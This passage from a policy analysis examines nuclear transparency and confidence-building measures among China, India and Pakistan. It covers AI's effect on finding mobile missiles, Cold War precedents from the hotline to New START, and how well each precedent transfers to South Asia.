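Coe and Vaynman wrote about agreed limits, which the SIPRI proposal would not set. Their reasoning still applies because they count voluntary reports as a form of openness and warn that readers can infer what a state left out of them. They also assume that states already publish any information that helps them, so whatever remains secret must be neutral or harmful to reveal. That assumption is too strong for governments that keep secrets out of habit. Coe and Vaynman themselves describe how Soviet leaders in the 1980s concluded that the military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. DRDO, or its counterparts in China and Pakistan, could have similar motives.

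They argue that the trade-off is more severe when the thing to be checked is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products, because monitoring has to be more intrusive, and when other secrets are kept in the same building, because monitoring is more dangerous. They note that warships should therefore be easier to limit than cyberweapons. This is discouraging for AI, since targeting software is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products, and India's main military AI laboratory also works on strategic systems.

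### Finding a mobile missile

All three states put nuclear missiles on vehicles because moving targets are hard to hit. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives off at 30 kilometres an hour. After ten minutes it could be anywhere within 5 kilometres, and after two hours anywhere within 60. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 2 kilometres, covering the smaller circle takes at least (5/2)² warheads, or seven after rounding up. Covering the larger circle takes at least (60/2)², or 900, which is more warheads than China and India have together. Roads and mountains would reduce both figures, but the number needed would still grow with the square of the delay.

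AI could shorten the delay. An attack that would be hopeless if people needed two hours to search a batch of images might look possible if software needed ten minutes. None of the three states is known to have a system this good, and clouds, tunnels and decoys would slow it down. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but they expect better sensors to make arms control easier, because states can check on each other without inspections. They credit satellites with the success of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos without making the silos much easier to destroy. But a sensor good enough to count mobile launchers is also good enough to target them.

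Like faster software, a careless disclosure makes launchers easier to find. If Pakistan published its launchers' usual routes, India would start its search with a much smaller area. Software also makes it easier to combine details that a ministry might have cleared separately as harmless, such as a photograph of a new shelter and a contract to strengthen a bridge.

### What an attacker can use

This objection is strongest against disclosures of location, and much weaker against others.

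| Disclosure | What a worried neighbour learns | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise nuclear use | little that it can check | almost none |
| Notice of a missile test | that the launch is not an attack | slight, and over once the missile lands |
| Total number of launchers | the size of the threat | shows when it has found them all |
| Where launchers are now | whether the force has dispersed | decisive |

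Even governments that value secrecy accept this distinction in practice. China agreed with Russia in 2009 that each would notify the other of ballistic missile launches, extended the agreement in 2020 for ten years, and notified Russia, the United States and others before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. India and Pakistan go further in one respect, sending each other the coordinates of their nuclear installations every January under a 1988 agreement. This reveals little, because a reactor cannot move and the other side has probably found it already. According to Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), analysts consider the lists incomplete, which suggests that each side leaves out what it thinks the other might not know.

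Negotiators can sometimes design a disclosure so that it does no harm. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, the United States proposed inspections at only one production site, with a sensor that would show only whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type. Soviet cheating elsewhere remained possible, but both sides judged the risk tolerable, and they signed the treaty in 1987.

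Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that would report only whether a state was complying. Iraq's experience shows that a rival can infiltrate such a third party. In South Asia, the proposal would also face India's refusal to let outsiders help resolve its disputes, which the commentary in The Jakarta Post describes as settled policy.

### India's condition on terrorism

Many sceptics think such designs are irrelevant when the other side has hostile aims. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, doubts that such opponents will limit the capabilities they need for their political goals. It adds that governments which value the negotiating process are reluctant to call out violations. Its argument is about adversaries of the United States and binding limits, so it applies more directly to a weapons ban than to a notice or a report.

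India makes a more specific objection to talks with Pakistan. Two days after the ceasefire of May 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said on television that terror and talks cannot go together, and that any talks with Pakistan would be about terrorism and the part of Kashmir that Pakistan holds. The strategic argument for this condition is that, if Pakistan shelters militants behind its nuclear weapons, as India says, the danger of escalation is one of the few things that might make Pakistan restrain them. A measure that made crises safer would then also reduce Pakistan's risk in sponsoring an attack. The counterargument is that escalation endangers India too, and that the risk of war does not deter militants who want one.

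Earlier Indian governments applied the condition more loosely. In January 2004 President Pervez Musharraf assured Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee that he would not let anyone use territory under Pakistan's control to support terrorism. India accepted the assurance, and the talks that followed produced three nuclear CBMs by 2007. The Mumbai attacks of 2008 stopped those talks, but in July 2009 the two countries' prime ministers said in a joint statement that action on terrorism should not be linked to the dialogue. The statement caused an uproar in India. The current condition is a political choice that a later government could change, but a government that relaxed it soon after an attack would face a strong backlash at home.

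In practice, India's condition does not cover the hotline between the Directors General of Military Operations, which both armies still use, or the annual exchange of lists. India might also exempt a notice about a stray drone if it treated the notice as routine military business, but a joint working group on AI would look much more like talks.

### Pakistan's restraint regime and no-war pact

Pakistan says it is willing to talk, and points to proposals going back to the 1990s. The best known is the Strategic Restraint Regime, which it put forward after the nuclear tests of 1998. Pakistani officials usually describe three linked parts: settling disputes, including Kashmir; restraint in nuclear weapons and missiles; and a balance of conventional forces. Pakistan made further proposals in 2012. Dawn (2025) reports that India has consistently dismissed them, citing different strategic priorities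 and calling China "the primary threat". Dawn is a Pakistani newspaper, but its summary of India's reasons is consistent with India's opposition at the UN to conventional arms control among neighbouring states.

The other standing offer is a no-war pact. General Zia-ul-Haq proposed one in 1981, and Pakistan still prefers this idea to a no-first-use pledge. The pact would forbid air strikes like those of 2019 and 2025 but would not clearly cover attacks by groups whose links to the state Pakistan denies. India would therefore give up its response without being able to hold Pakistan to anything in return. Pakistan has a similar problem with India's proposal of no first use, which would remove Pakistan's answer to an Indian invasion and leave the Indian army as it is.

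India and Pakistan have also swapped positions over time on whether to settle disputes first. In 1949 and 1950 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a declaration against war, while Pakistan's Liaquat Ali Khan wanted to agree first on procedures for settling Kashmir and the other disputes. This suggests that the demand to settle disputes first comes from whichever side expects to lose by promising restraint in the meantime. In his London speech, Jamil offered talks on all disputes, including Kashmir, with a crisis management mechanism as the first step. The offer puts the easier measure first, as supporters of CBMs would wish, but it ties the mechanism to a discussion of Kashmir that India does not want.

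### China and India's nuclear status

The political obstacle between China and India is India's nuclear status. In June 1998, after the Indian and Pakistani tests, China and the rest of the Security Council adopted resolution 1172, which recalled that neither India nor Pakistan could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China proposed a treaty on mutual no first use in 1994 and again in 2024, but only to the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states. None of them has made an unconditional no-first-use pledge like China's. India has made nearly the same pledge, but China has not asked it to join the treaty.

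India's nuclear status cannot be the whole explanation, because Pakistan has the same status. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the countries with which China has held consultations on arms control and non-proliferation since 2022. The list, which is not exhaustive, includes Pakistan and Israel, both nuclear-armed and outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not India. Such consultations mainly cover policies and treaty diplomacy, not each other's forces. Still, they let China discuss arms control with states whose nuclear status it does not accept. Military AI would be an easy topic to include, and India could ask for consultations without asking China to recognize it as a nuclear-weapon state.

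China also argues that political disputes should be settled first, and directs that argument at the United States. The white paper puts preventing crises ahead of managing them, and condemns states that call for risk reduction while provoking confrontation. India could make much the same argument to China about their border. For years after the 2020 clashes, India's foreign minister insisted that the state of the border would determine the state of the relationship.

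### Whether CBMs postpone a settlement

Some critics go further and argue that CBMs can take the place of a settlement. Once a disputed line is quiet and the hotlines work, the side content with the status quo has less reason to negotiate. Pakistani writers have long made this complaint about Kashmir, where India holds the most populous part and Pakistan wants change. Another risk, according to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, is that a government that seems too eager for arms control may invite the other side to demand gains in political disputes. Pakistan could therefore suspect that CBMs would sideline the Kashmir dispute, while India could suspect that Pakistan would use them to reopen it.

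Experience elsewhere doesn't support waiting for a settlement. An article in War on the Rocks concludes, from a range of cases beyond the American and Russian ones, that arms control is possible when relations are tense as well as when they are better. Coe and Vaynman's theory also gives reason to doubt that disputes must be settled first. In their model, sufficient monitoring removes the need for trust, whatever either side's aims. The obstacle is the danger that monitoring poses to the state being watched. Politics still matters in the model, though, because a state that refrains from arming receives a better offer on the disputed issues in return.

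India and Pakistan reached their nuclear agreements during political openings, although they had settled no dispute. They signed the 1988 agreement on nuclear installations four months after Zia's death and weeks after Benazir Bhutto took office. That timing fits the argument of Vaynman's book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that uncertainty after a change of leadership can make agreements between adversaries possible. The three later measures followed Musharraf's assurance on terrorism. The Stimson Center memo recommends insulating nuclear talks from political shocks, but India and Pakistan have not yet found a way to start such talks without a thaw in relations.

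The same years are the best evidence against the idea that CBMs crowd out a settlement. While officials were agreeing on missile tests and nuclear accidents, a backchannel between the two leaders was working on Kashmir. By 2007 it had produced a four-point formula that would have kept the borders in place but opened them to movement, with self-government, fewer troops and some joint supervision. Then Musharraf lost his authority at home, and the Mumbai attacks ended the talks. Neither government adopted the formula, but the nuclear agreements remained in force.

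## What Euro-Atlantic transparency achieved and whether it transfers

Topychkanov presents the openness that Verbruggen describes in the Euro-Atlantic states as an example for China, India and Pakistan. Transparency there has taken two forms. Governments explain their forces to their own parliaments, taxpayers and journalists, and foreign planners read those explanations too. Washington and Moscow have also spent decades exchanging notices, data and inspectors. The SIPRI example is domestic openness, but nearly all the evidence on whether transparency lowers the risk of war comes from the exchanges between Washington and Moscow.

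### Openness at home

Verbruggen's chapter in Topychkanov's volume surveys what AI does in American and European forces but does not discuss transparency. She reports that AI will help steer the next French, British and American ballistic missile submarines and improve underwater detection. In new aircraft, AI filters and combines sensor data for the pilot and suggests courses of action. She adds that France and the United States have said their nuclear missions will have crews aboard for now.

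Only one of her footnotes cites a document from a national government or parliament, the record of a June 2019 hearing of the French National Assembly's defence committee with the commander of France's submarine forces. The rest cite trade magazines, think tanks, academic journals and news agencies. One is a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon programme that uses AI to look for hidden nuclear missiles. Readers learned of that programme from a reporter, and the news is unlikely to have reassured a government that hides its missiles.

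Much of this openness comes from how these countries govern themselves. Each year the Pentagon sends Congress thousands of pages describing its unclassified research programmes one by one, with the money spent and requested. Companies advertise their products to win contracts, and officers give interviews to defend their budgets. If Pakistan's military published a paper on its AI research, no committee could question its claims and few reporters would be free to look for what it left out. India comes closer to having this kind of scrutiny. Topychkanov notes that its state and independent media give a sense of the scale of its military AI programmes. The label "Euro-Atlantic" also overstates how widely this openness is shared, since Meegoda, in the same volume, considers the United States virtually alone among nuclear powers in openly publishing and debating its military doctrine.

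Openness at home prevents some mistakes. In the late 1950s American intelligence had no Soviet budget debates to read, and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a handful. By then Washington had sped up its own missile programmes, so Soviet secrecy helped create a larger threat to the Soviet Union.

But accurate information can also be alarming. Verbruggen concludes from open sources that AI makes nuclear forces harder to hide and conventional weapons better at hitting them. A Russian officer who read the same sources would have good reason to worry about his submarines. She does not claim that Western openness has calmed Russia or China, and her chapter contains no evidence that it has.

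### Messages between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed about twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed to connect their capitals directly, and the hotline opened on 30 August 1963. It was a teleprinter line. Written messages gave leaders time to think, and each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a bad translation.

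The leaders first used the line during a war in June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages over the Arab–Israeli conflict. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the carrier aircraft heading toward the ship were going to investigate the attack. Soviet ships in the area could watch where the aircraft went, so Moscow could check the message. President Nixon used the line in December 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan.

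American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea banned mock attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. It gave ships signals for announcing their manoeuvres and required advance warning of dangerous activities on the high seas. Naval officers from both sides also met every year to review incidents. American officials counted more than a hundred incidents a year in the late 1960s and about forty a year in the early 1980s.

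The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, and it applied only on the high seas. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow had closed to foreign navies but Washington considered open to peaceful passage. The two governments had to agree on a common reading of the law of the sea in 1989 before they could treat such encounters as routine.

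In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who championed the idea, also wanted the centres to help if terrorists or a third country set off a nuclear weapon, but the governments limited them to exchanging written notices. A May 1988 agreement gave the centres one of their main tasks, which is to notify the other side at least 24 hours before the launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area.

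A launch notice works only if the receiving government passes it on to its radar crews. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after informing Russia and other countries, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and officers reportedly activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The centres still carry messages, even though relations are now much worse. In November 2024 Russia used its centre to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement did not require this warning, because the agreement covers only longer-range and submarine-launched missiles.

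### Rules for exercises and flights

European governments worried that a large exercise could hide preparations for an invasion. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked its 35 signatories to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, and let the host decide whether to invite observers. The Stockholm Document of September 1986 turned these requests into political obligations. States had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and invite observers to the larger ones. A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection. The host could not refuse, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. Inspectors had to be in the area within 36 hours. American officers carried out the first such inspection on Soviet territory in August 1987, at an exercise near Minsk.

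The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990 and went through several later editions. It added a yearly exchange of data on units, major weapons and military budgets, and visits to check the data. It also allowed a state worried by a neighbour's unusual military activity to ask for an explanation, and the neighbour had 48 hours to reply.

The Stockholm thresholds counted troops and tanks, so they would not have required notice of one of the most dangerous exercises of the Cold War. In November 1983 NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer, a command-post exercise that involved few troops or tanks. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert, and historians still disagree about how close it came to believing that an attack was coming. Russia later exploited another gap, an exemption for exercises that begin without warning to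 the troops taking part. President Vladimir Putin ordered one with about 150,000 troops in February 2014, as Russian forces were seizing Crimea.

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. The observing state gave 72 hours' notice, and officers from the observed country flew along. The cameras could resolve objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to recognise a tank, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. Each country had to accept a yearly quota of flights roughly in proportion to its size, up to 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus combined. The members, 34 at the peak, had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020. The United States had better pictures from its satellites, so the flights did more for smaller countries, which gained evidence of their own that they could show to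 others.

### Counting warheads under New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, was in force from 2011 to 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its predecessor assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so counting missiles gave only an upper limit on warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. New START limited the warheads themselves, so inspectors had to count them.

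Each side gave every missile and bomber a unique number and sent the other a database showing where each one was. Each had to notify the other of a move, a test launch or a change in the data. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile. The hosts opened it with covers over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. This is a good example of the kind of check Coe and Vaynman look for, which catches cheating and reveals little else.

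Inspecting a small random sample can reveal widespread cheating. If a tenth of Russia's missiles carried more warheads than it declared, and American inspectors picked ten missiles a year at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, in a year and about 96 per cent over three years. Cheating with two or three missiles would be much harder to catch, but would bring very little military advantage.

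Both sides used the system heavily. According to the U.S. State Department, the United States reported 1,737 deployed warheads in March 2012 and Russia reported 1,492. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) records that both met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counted 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications by 2020, or roughly six notifications a day. The treaty allowed the two sides a combined 36 inspections a year, or 324 over nine years, so they kept inspecting each other at nearly the maximum rate after Russia annexed Crimea, when they trusted each other very little.

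### Cuts and figures without a treaty

The largest unilateral step of the period came on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. By one common estimate, the two sides took about 17,000 tactical weapons out of service. They did so without negotiating a text, which would probably have taken years.

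Both leaders had unusually strong reasons to act. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised doubts about who would control thousands of small, portable weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. Many of the American weapons had lost most of their purpose because they would have exploded in newly reunited Germany or in countries that had just left the Soviet bloc. One drawback of moving so quickly was that neither side ever inspected the other's cuts, and American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its share. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate verifiable limits on these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

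Western governments also published the size of their arsenals without asking for anything in return. France announced in 2008 that it would keep fewer than 300 warheads. In 2010 the United States disclosed a stockpile of 5,113, and Britain a ceiling of 225. Russia and China did not publish their own totals. The figures helped diplomats from non-nuclear states judge whether the three countries were disarming, but there is little sign that they changed Russian or Chinese behaviour.

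### Whether openness built trust

Open Skies is close to an experiment because American presidents proposed much the same idea twice. Khrushchev dismissed Eisenhower's 1955 proposal as spying, but Moscow signed a treaty within three years of George H. W. Bush reviving the idea in 1989. Moscow became more willing because the Soviet leadership had changed its mind about the West. Aircraft and cameras had also improved, but this made the flights more intrusive, so it cannot explain the change.

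The Stockholm talks had a similar turning point. They opened in January 1984, a few weeks after the Soviet Union had walked out of missile negotiations in Geneva, and made little progress for two years. Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and in August 1986 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, came to Stockholm to accept the inspections on Soviet soil that Western governments had asked for all along. The 35 states agreed on a text three weeks later.

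The most intrusive measures therefore followed political change, though they may then have reinforced it. Soviet officers who had been through one inspection in 1987 could more easily accept the next, and American senators who doubted Gorbachev could rely on inspections instead of his word. But many aspects of East-West relations improved at once between 1986 and 1992, so nobody can say how much slower progress would have been without inspectors.

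Older and simpler measures began under worse conditions and lasted longer:

| Measure | When it began | What happened when relations worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis | survived; the two sides agreed to add fax machines in July 1984 |
| Incidents at sea | 1972, while both navies were competing worldwide | survived; officers still met after the invasion of Afghanistan and the 1983 shooting down of a Korean airliner |
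| Exercise rules | 1986, in Gorbachev's second year | Russia avoided them in 2014 and later stopped sending its yearly data |
| Launch notices | 1988, during arms reduction talks | survived; Russia said in 2023 that it would continue them |
| Open Skies | 1992, after the Soviet collapse | the United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
| New START | 2010, during an attempt to improve relations | inspections stopped in 2020, Russian data in 2023, the treaty in 2026 |

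The hotline (1963) and the naval agreement (1972) were both made while relations were easing, in the same years as the partial ban on nuclear tests and the first limits on strategic weapons. Each followed events that had frightened both sides, a crisis before the hotline and a run of collisions before the naval agreement. Both measures kept working afterwards, even when the two sides had almost no trust in each other. A captain gains from a rule against collisions whatever he thinks of the other captain, and he gives away hardly any secrets by obeying it. Warhead inspections reveal more, and they do little for a government that has decided the other side is an enemy.

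The simple measures prevented some accidents and misreadings, but they did not make the two governments friendly. Both measures were in place in the early 1980s, when relations were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis. It would be unfair to judge them by whether they improved relations.

Declarations of good intent are weaker evidence still. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev stated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* argues that this helped to create the conditions for the treaties of 1987 and 1991. It may have, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states repeated the statement on 3 January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. New START, the US-Russian arms control treaty then in force, later expired without a successor. The different outcomes evidently depended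 on the politics of each period rather than on the statement itself.

### What is left

Disputes over territory and accusations of cheating had weakened the European measures well before the war in Ukraine. Russia limited the length of Open Skies Treaty flights over Kaliningrad, its exclave between Poland and Lithuania. It also barred flights near its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, breakaway regions that it recognizes as independent but nearly all other countries consider part of Georgia. The first Trump administration cited such restrictions when it announced the US withdrawal, which took effect in November 2020. Russia withdrew in December 2021. The remaining members still fly over one another, but the two countries whose forces the treaty mainly concerned have left.

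In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document's question procedure to ask Russia about the troops massing on Ukraine's border. According to Kyiv, Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed. The procedure could not stop an invasion, but Russia's silence was informative because a government with an innocent explanation had every reason to give one.

New START weakened over six years. In March 2020 both sides agreed to stop inspections because of the pandemic. The U.S. State Department (2023) records that Russia last announced an inspection in the United States on 25 February 2020 and refused an American inspection in August 2022. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he demanded that Washington end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. Russia stopped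 sending data and most notifications but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States withheld its own data in response. In May 2023 it nevertheless published its current totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, and invited Russia to do the same, but Russia did not.

Without inspectors, American knowledge of Russia's forces became less exact. In January 2025 the State Department had high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says this judgement came from satellites and other national intelligence. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. This suggests that inspections could settle a dispute over a few dozen warheads, while national intelligence also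 offered protection against a large secret build-up.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump had said this sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one instead. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to begin talks soon, and that the Kremlin's spokesman ruled out any informal extension. Russian officials said on 11 February that they would observe the limits for as long as the United States did. Little had come of this by August, when the Russian daily Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source as saying that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further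 initiatives. The two armed forces did restore a high-level link they had suspended in 2021.

The United States and Russia can now each add warheads to missiles they already have. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double, though it considers a full build-up very unlikely. It expects that without the data exchanges, planners will rely more on worst-case assumptions.

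On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Mint reports that they set no timetable and did not mention a three-way treaty. An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) thought China had avoided committing to negotiations it considers unfair.

The three Western powers publish less than they did a decade ago. Britain raised its ceiling to 260 warheads in 2021 and stopped saying how many it keeps ready for use. France gave a figure of 300 in 2015, but in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase and said France would no longer publish its total. The latest American figure appears to be from July 2024, when the Biden administration reported a stockpile of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. All three still publish strategy papers and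 answer to legislatures that question ministers and vote on budgets. The example that SIPRI recommended in 2020 is therefore a weaker model for disclosing numbers than it was, and what remains is mainly the practice of public debate.

### Two rough equals and three unequal states

New START worked between two countries that could accept the same limit on warheads. No single limit would suit both China and India. A limit of 200 would require China to dismantle about two-thirds of its arsenal, and a limit of 620 would allow India to more than triple its own. India's and Pakistan's arsenals are much closer in size. In interviews in 2011, Indian and Pakistani officials told Topychkanov that the other side's capacity to build weapons was more or less clear to them. But he found India more concerned with controlling China's arsenal than Pakistan's, while China showed no interest in exchanging data.

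The United States now has a similar complaint. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes the American under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, as saying that a bilateral treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate" in 2026. He had in mind China's build-up and Russia's tactical weapons. If the United States and Russia, which hold more than four-fifths of the world's warheads, can no longer reach a bilateral agreement, India and Pakistan are unlikely to reach one while China's forces grow.

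Inspections would also expose more of a small force. Ten warhead counts a year would cover about one in seventy of the 700 deployed missiles and bombers that New START allowed each side, but one in ten of a force of 100 launchers. Each visit to the smaller force would also show a foreign officer more about how it is hidden. The satellite-based verification that the Federation of American Scientists now discusses would avoid the visits, but it would have to track mobile launchers, and Pakistan fears that tracking most.

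Britain and France are better comparisons than the superpowers because their arsenals are about the size of India's and Pakistan's, and they published totals without accepting warhead inspections. But each keeps a missile submarine at sea at all times, so an enemy who knows the total still cannot find the whole force. Both are also US allies. Pakistan has neither advantage, and India's submarine patrols are only beginning.

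### Distance, borders, militants and status

Meegoda contrasts the long distance between the superpowers, which gave leaders more time in some crises, with missile flights of under ten minutes in South Asia. Land-based missiles took about half an hour to fly between Washington and Moscow, but European governments agreed to notices and inspections even though opposing forces were much closer. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany had a range of about 1,800 kilometres and a flight time of roughly ten minutes, and NATO and Warsaw Pact armies faced each other across the border between the two Germanys. Distance matters most for messages sent after a launch, and very little for notices sent a day or six weeks ahead.

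Accepted borders were a more serious condition. West Germany signed treaties in the early 1970s that accepted the existing frontiers in practice, and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 contained both a promise not to violate frontiers by force and the first rules on announcing exercises. A state could then list the troops in a district without anyone disputing whose district it was. The rules worked badly wherever borders were disputed, as with the Open Skies flights near Abkhazia. If India published a map of its exercise areas in Arunachal Pradesh, it would be asserting ownership of land that China claims. An agreement can state that it does not affect either side's claims, and India has agreed rules on exercises with both neighbours, but inspections and overflights would raise the question of whose permission is needed. The naval agreement avoids this problem because nobody claims ownership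 of the open ocean, so it would suit the Arabian Sea and the Indian Ocean much better than the Himalayas.

No Euro-Atlantic measure deals adequately with militant groups. Meegoda observes that neither superpower suffered terrorist attacks on its own soil that it believed came from the other. The measures dealt with armies that might misread each other's movements, whereas a crisis over Kashmir usually starts with an attack by gunmen. India then wants to know who sent them, and it could not learn this by exchanging data on tanks. If India decides to retaliate, it will want surprise, so it has no reason to announce its movements. The Vienna question procedure would also be slow, since it allows 48 hours for a reply, half the length of the four-day conflict of May 2025.

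European experience is more encouraging on the question of recognised status. In the early 1970s West Germany refused to treat East Germany as a foreign country, and the two exchanged "permanent representatives" instead of ambassadors. Both were nevertheless among the 35 states that signed the Helsinki and Stockholm texts. Signing a multilateral document let them make commitments to each other without settling each other's status. China could do the same with India, as it already does in UN talks, but not in a bilateral treaty.

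| Measure | What it relied on | Fit with China, India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines and risk reduction centres | staff with permission to send messages | good for each pair, if leaders allow their use |
| Incidents at sea | waters that both sides accept as open | good for surface ships, poor for submarines |
| Launch notices | a day's warning and a working channel | good; China and India have no such agreement |
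| Notice of exercises | borders that both sides accept in practice | partial, with wording that protects claims |
| Inspections and overflights | accepted borders and some political goodwill | poor |
| Equal ceilings with warhead counts | two rough equals with large forces | poor |
| Published totals | forces that can survive being counted | easiest for China, hardest for Pakistan |
| Mutual cuts without a treaty | surplus weapons and a political upheaval | poor |
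| Openness at home | legislatures and a free press | partial in India, poor elsewhere |

Launch notices between China and India look like the easiest addition, since they would not reveal hidden forces or refer to the border. Both countries already warn aircraft and ships to avoid the danger area before most long-range tests, so much of the information is public. The Hague Code of Conduct offers a way around the problem of India's nuclear status. Under this voluntary 2002 arrangement, more than 140 states promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. India joined in 2016, but China and Pakistan have not joined.

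## How the region's agreements held up in crises

India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests for two decades, under a kind of agreement that India and China lack. India and Pakistan also have other nuclear agreements, and India and China have rules for soldiers along the Line of Actual Control. Three crises and one accident since 2019 have shown which of these measures governments use under pressure.

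### The nuclear agreements between India and Pakistan

The first agreement came out of fear of air raids. After Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, in June 1981, Pakistan's leaders began to worry about their own nuclear plants. In 1984 they reportedly received intelligence about a joint Indian and Israeli plan to attack the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Indian planners worried too, because Pakistan was buying American F-16s that might reach Indian reactors. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024), a joint paper by a Pakistani and an Indian scholar, attributes the agreement partly to this shared vulnerability and partly to the personal commitment of the leaders who negotiated it.

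The one-page *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), archived by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, bars each side from directly or indirectly trying to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and stores with significant quantities of radioactive material. Each year the two governments exchange lists that must give the coordinates of every such site. The ban has no exceptions, whereas the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect only nuclear power stations, and only under certain conditions.

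India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year since 1992, including in January 2002, when hundreds of thousands of their troops faced each other along the border. They exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the four-day conflict. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that diplomats handed over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi. *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), from News On AIR, part of India's public broadcaster, reported that it was the 35th consecutive exchange.

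The Lahore memorandum of February 1999, which the two foreign secretaries signed nine months after the nuclear tests, was much more ambitious. Its text, in NTI's *Lahore Declaration* (1999), contains eight undertakings. Seven of them turned out as follows:

| Undertaking in 1999 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Consult on security concepts and nuclear doctrines | officials did so in 2005 |
| Give notice of ballistic missile tests | agreement in 2005 |
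| Report nuclear accidents at once | agreement in 2007 |
| Continue the moratorium on nuclear tests | both have kept it |
| Agree on rules for incidents at sea | no agreement |
| Review existing CBMs periodically | talks lapsed after 2012 |
| Improve communication links | plans in 2004 and 2005 for a foreign secretaries' hotline and a better DGMO line |

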